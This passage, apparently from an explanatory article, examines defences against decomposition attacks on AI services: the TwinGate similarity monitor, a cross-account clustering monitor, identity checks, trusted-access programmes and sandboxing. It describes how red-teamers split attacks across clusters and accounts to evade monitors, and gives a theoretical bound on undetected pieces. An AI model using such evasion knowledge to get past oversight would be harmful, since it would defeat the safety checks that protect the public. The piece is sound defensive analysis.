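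When a request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier request with almost the same ordinary meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise it compares the second list, *z*ₜ, with the lists *z*ⱼ for all earlier requests, and blocks the new request if

max over *j* of (*z*ₜ · *z*ⱼ) > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold chosen on separate data. If the shop had trained TwinGate on attempts to obtain recipes, the celery question would pass on Monday because there was nothing to match it. The mixing question on Friday might then fall close to it and be blocked, whichever account sent it.

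TwinGate blocked at least one piece of 77% of harmful goals while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A sequential monitor with a similar detection rate had a false positive rate above 10%. On average, TwinGate first blocked an attack at about the third request. In a test with an automated attacker, the attack success rate fell from about 99% without a defence to 9% with TwinGate. Attackers who knew TwinGate's design and internal values reached at most 18%, and further attempts did not help them much. Failed attempts remain in TwinGate's memory, which makes later pieces of the same attack easier to match.

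These results seem to contradict the August analysis, but the two studies used different harmless requests. The harmless requests in the TwinGate study came from general collections of questions and instructions, and the researchers did not match them to the attacks piece by piece. TwinGate does not check whether the answers go to the same person. If an allergic customer asks about celery and a keen cook later asks about mixing, TwinGate may block the cook. A test with few such pairs cannot measure how often this happens.

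The TwinGate study also gives a theoretical limit on how many pieces could escape detection. If the useful requests for a goal occupy a region of radius *R* in *d* dimensions, and two requests must be at least *r* apart to avoid a match, the limit is (2*R*/*r*)^*d*. This is weak protection because, with *R* = *r* and 20 dimensions, the limit is about a million pieces, and the patient customer needs only three.

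Memory is another constraint. One 40-gigabyte processor held about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, before TwinGate slowed down sharply. A week at that rate is about 605 million requests. TwinGate worked almost as well when it merged similar requests and stored only a quarter as many entries, so covering the week might take about 25 such processors. A large company could afford this, but it would be keeping traces of every user's questions and comparing them with everyone else's.

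### Grouping conversations across accounts

Brown and colleagues use language models to judge requests from different accounts together, but only when something looks suspicious. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then places the request in a cluster with similar ones from other users and keeps the most suspicious examples. If the request scores high or its cluster has enough moderately suspicious examples, another model reads the related examples and decides whether they form an attack. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

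To test this, they simulated cyberattacks spread across accounts. A standard monitor caught these only a fifth as often as attacks within one conversation. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4–3.1%, while the standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

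The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and attacks on a real service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so this study does not measure the effect on honest security workers who need the same pieces as an attacker.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found that it could split one attack between clusters and that ambiguous examples could linger and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack from different accounts. This reuse is a real weakness for attackers, and the August analysis assumes it does not exist. Still, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker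 can hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

### Verified identity and the cost of new accounts

Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs evidence from outside the requests, or some control over what people can do with the answers. Verified identity is the most direct example. If the shop checked identity documents, it could discover that one person owned all three accounts. Honest customers would also have lasting, recognisable histories, which would make a useful defence possible.

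AI companies expanded identity checks in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* ("What! ChatGPT wants face verification too?") describes a request in ChatGPT in June for an identity document and a live selfie. Anthropic told Claude users that it would introduce similar checks on 8 July for access to certain features, for safety and for legal compliance. Some users compared the process to opening a bank account, and others said they would switch to models that run on their own computers, where the company could not monitor their requests.

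Identity checks can also make new accounts harder to get. According to the same report, OpenAI lets developers use an identity document to verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker with one document would need about six months to verify three organisations, and the document would still link them. The rule therefore limits both retries and the number of unlinked accounts. But the checks will also exclude some honest developers. OpenAI accepts only physical documents, and Forrester expects in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that it will accept them only from permitted countries.

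Even perfect identity checks establish only who holds each account. Three friends with genuine documents can each ask one question and combine the answers outside the service.

### Authorised access, delay and control over use

A service can reserve its riskiest capabilities for people with a good reason to use them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as based on the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme began in February with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes further levels of access for people who give more evidence that they are defenders.

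Members have to give up some privacy and convenience. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a bank-style know-your-customer check. From 1 September 2026, they also need a hardware-backed passkey, which should make it harder for anyone else to use their accounts. Members without one return to standard access. An independent researcher who cannot or will not meet these conditions loses capabilities that an established company can keep.

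Delay can help if it gives the service time to find connections between accounts. The shop could hold its answer about mixing for a few days while it checks who else has asked, though the keen cook would also have to wait. In June 2026, companies used delay much more broadly by restricting access to entire models. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US government, and that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

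These restrictions were a response to cybersecurity risks in general, not decomposition attacks specifically, but they illustrate the drawback of limiting access. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that many security experts criticised the government's actions against Anthropic, which had also left users without its Fable 5 model for two weeks. One of them, Alex Stamos, had reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

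A service can also control how people use its help, through restricted tools or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. If a user only needs a program's output, the service could run the program in its own sandbox and return only the result. The user would then have less to combine with other answers, but would have to work inside the company's system and let the company see more of what they are doing.
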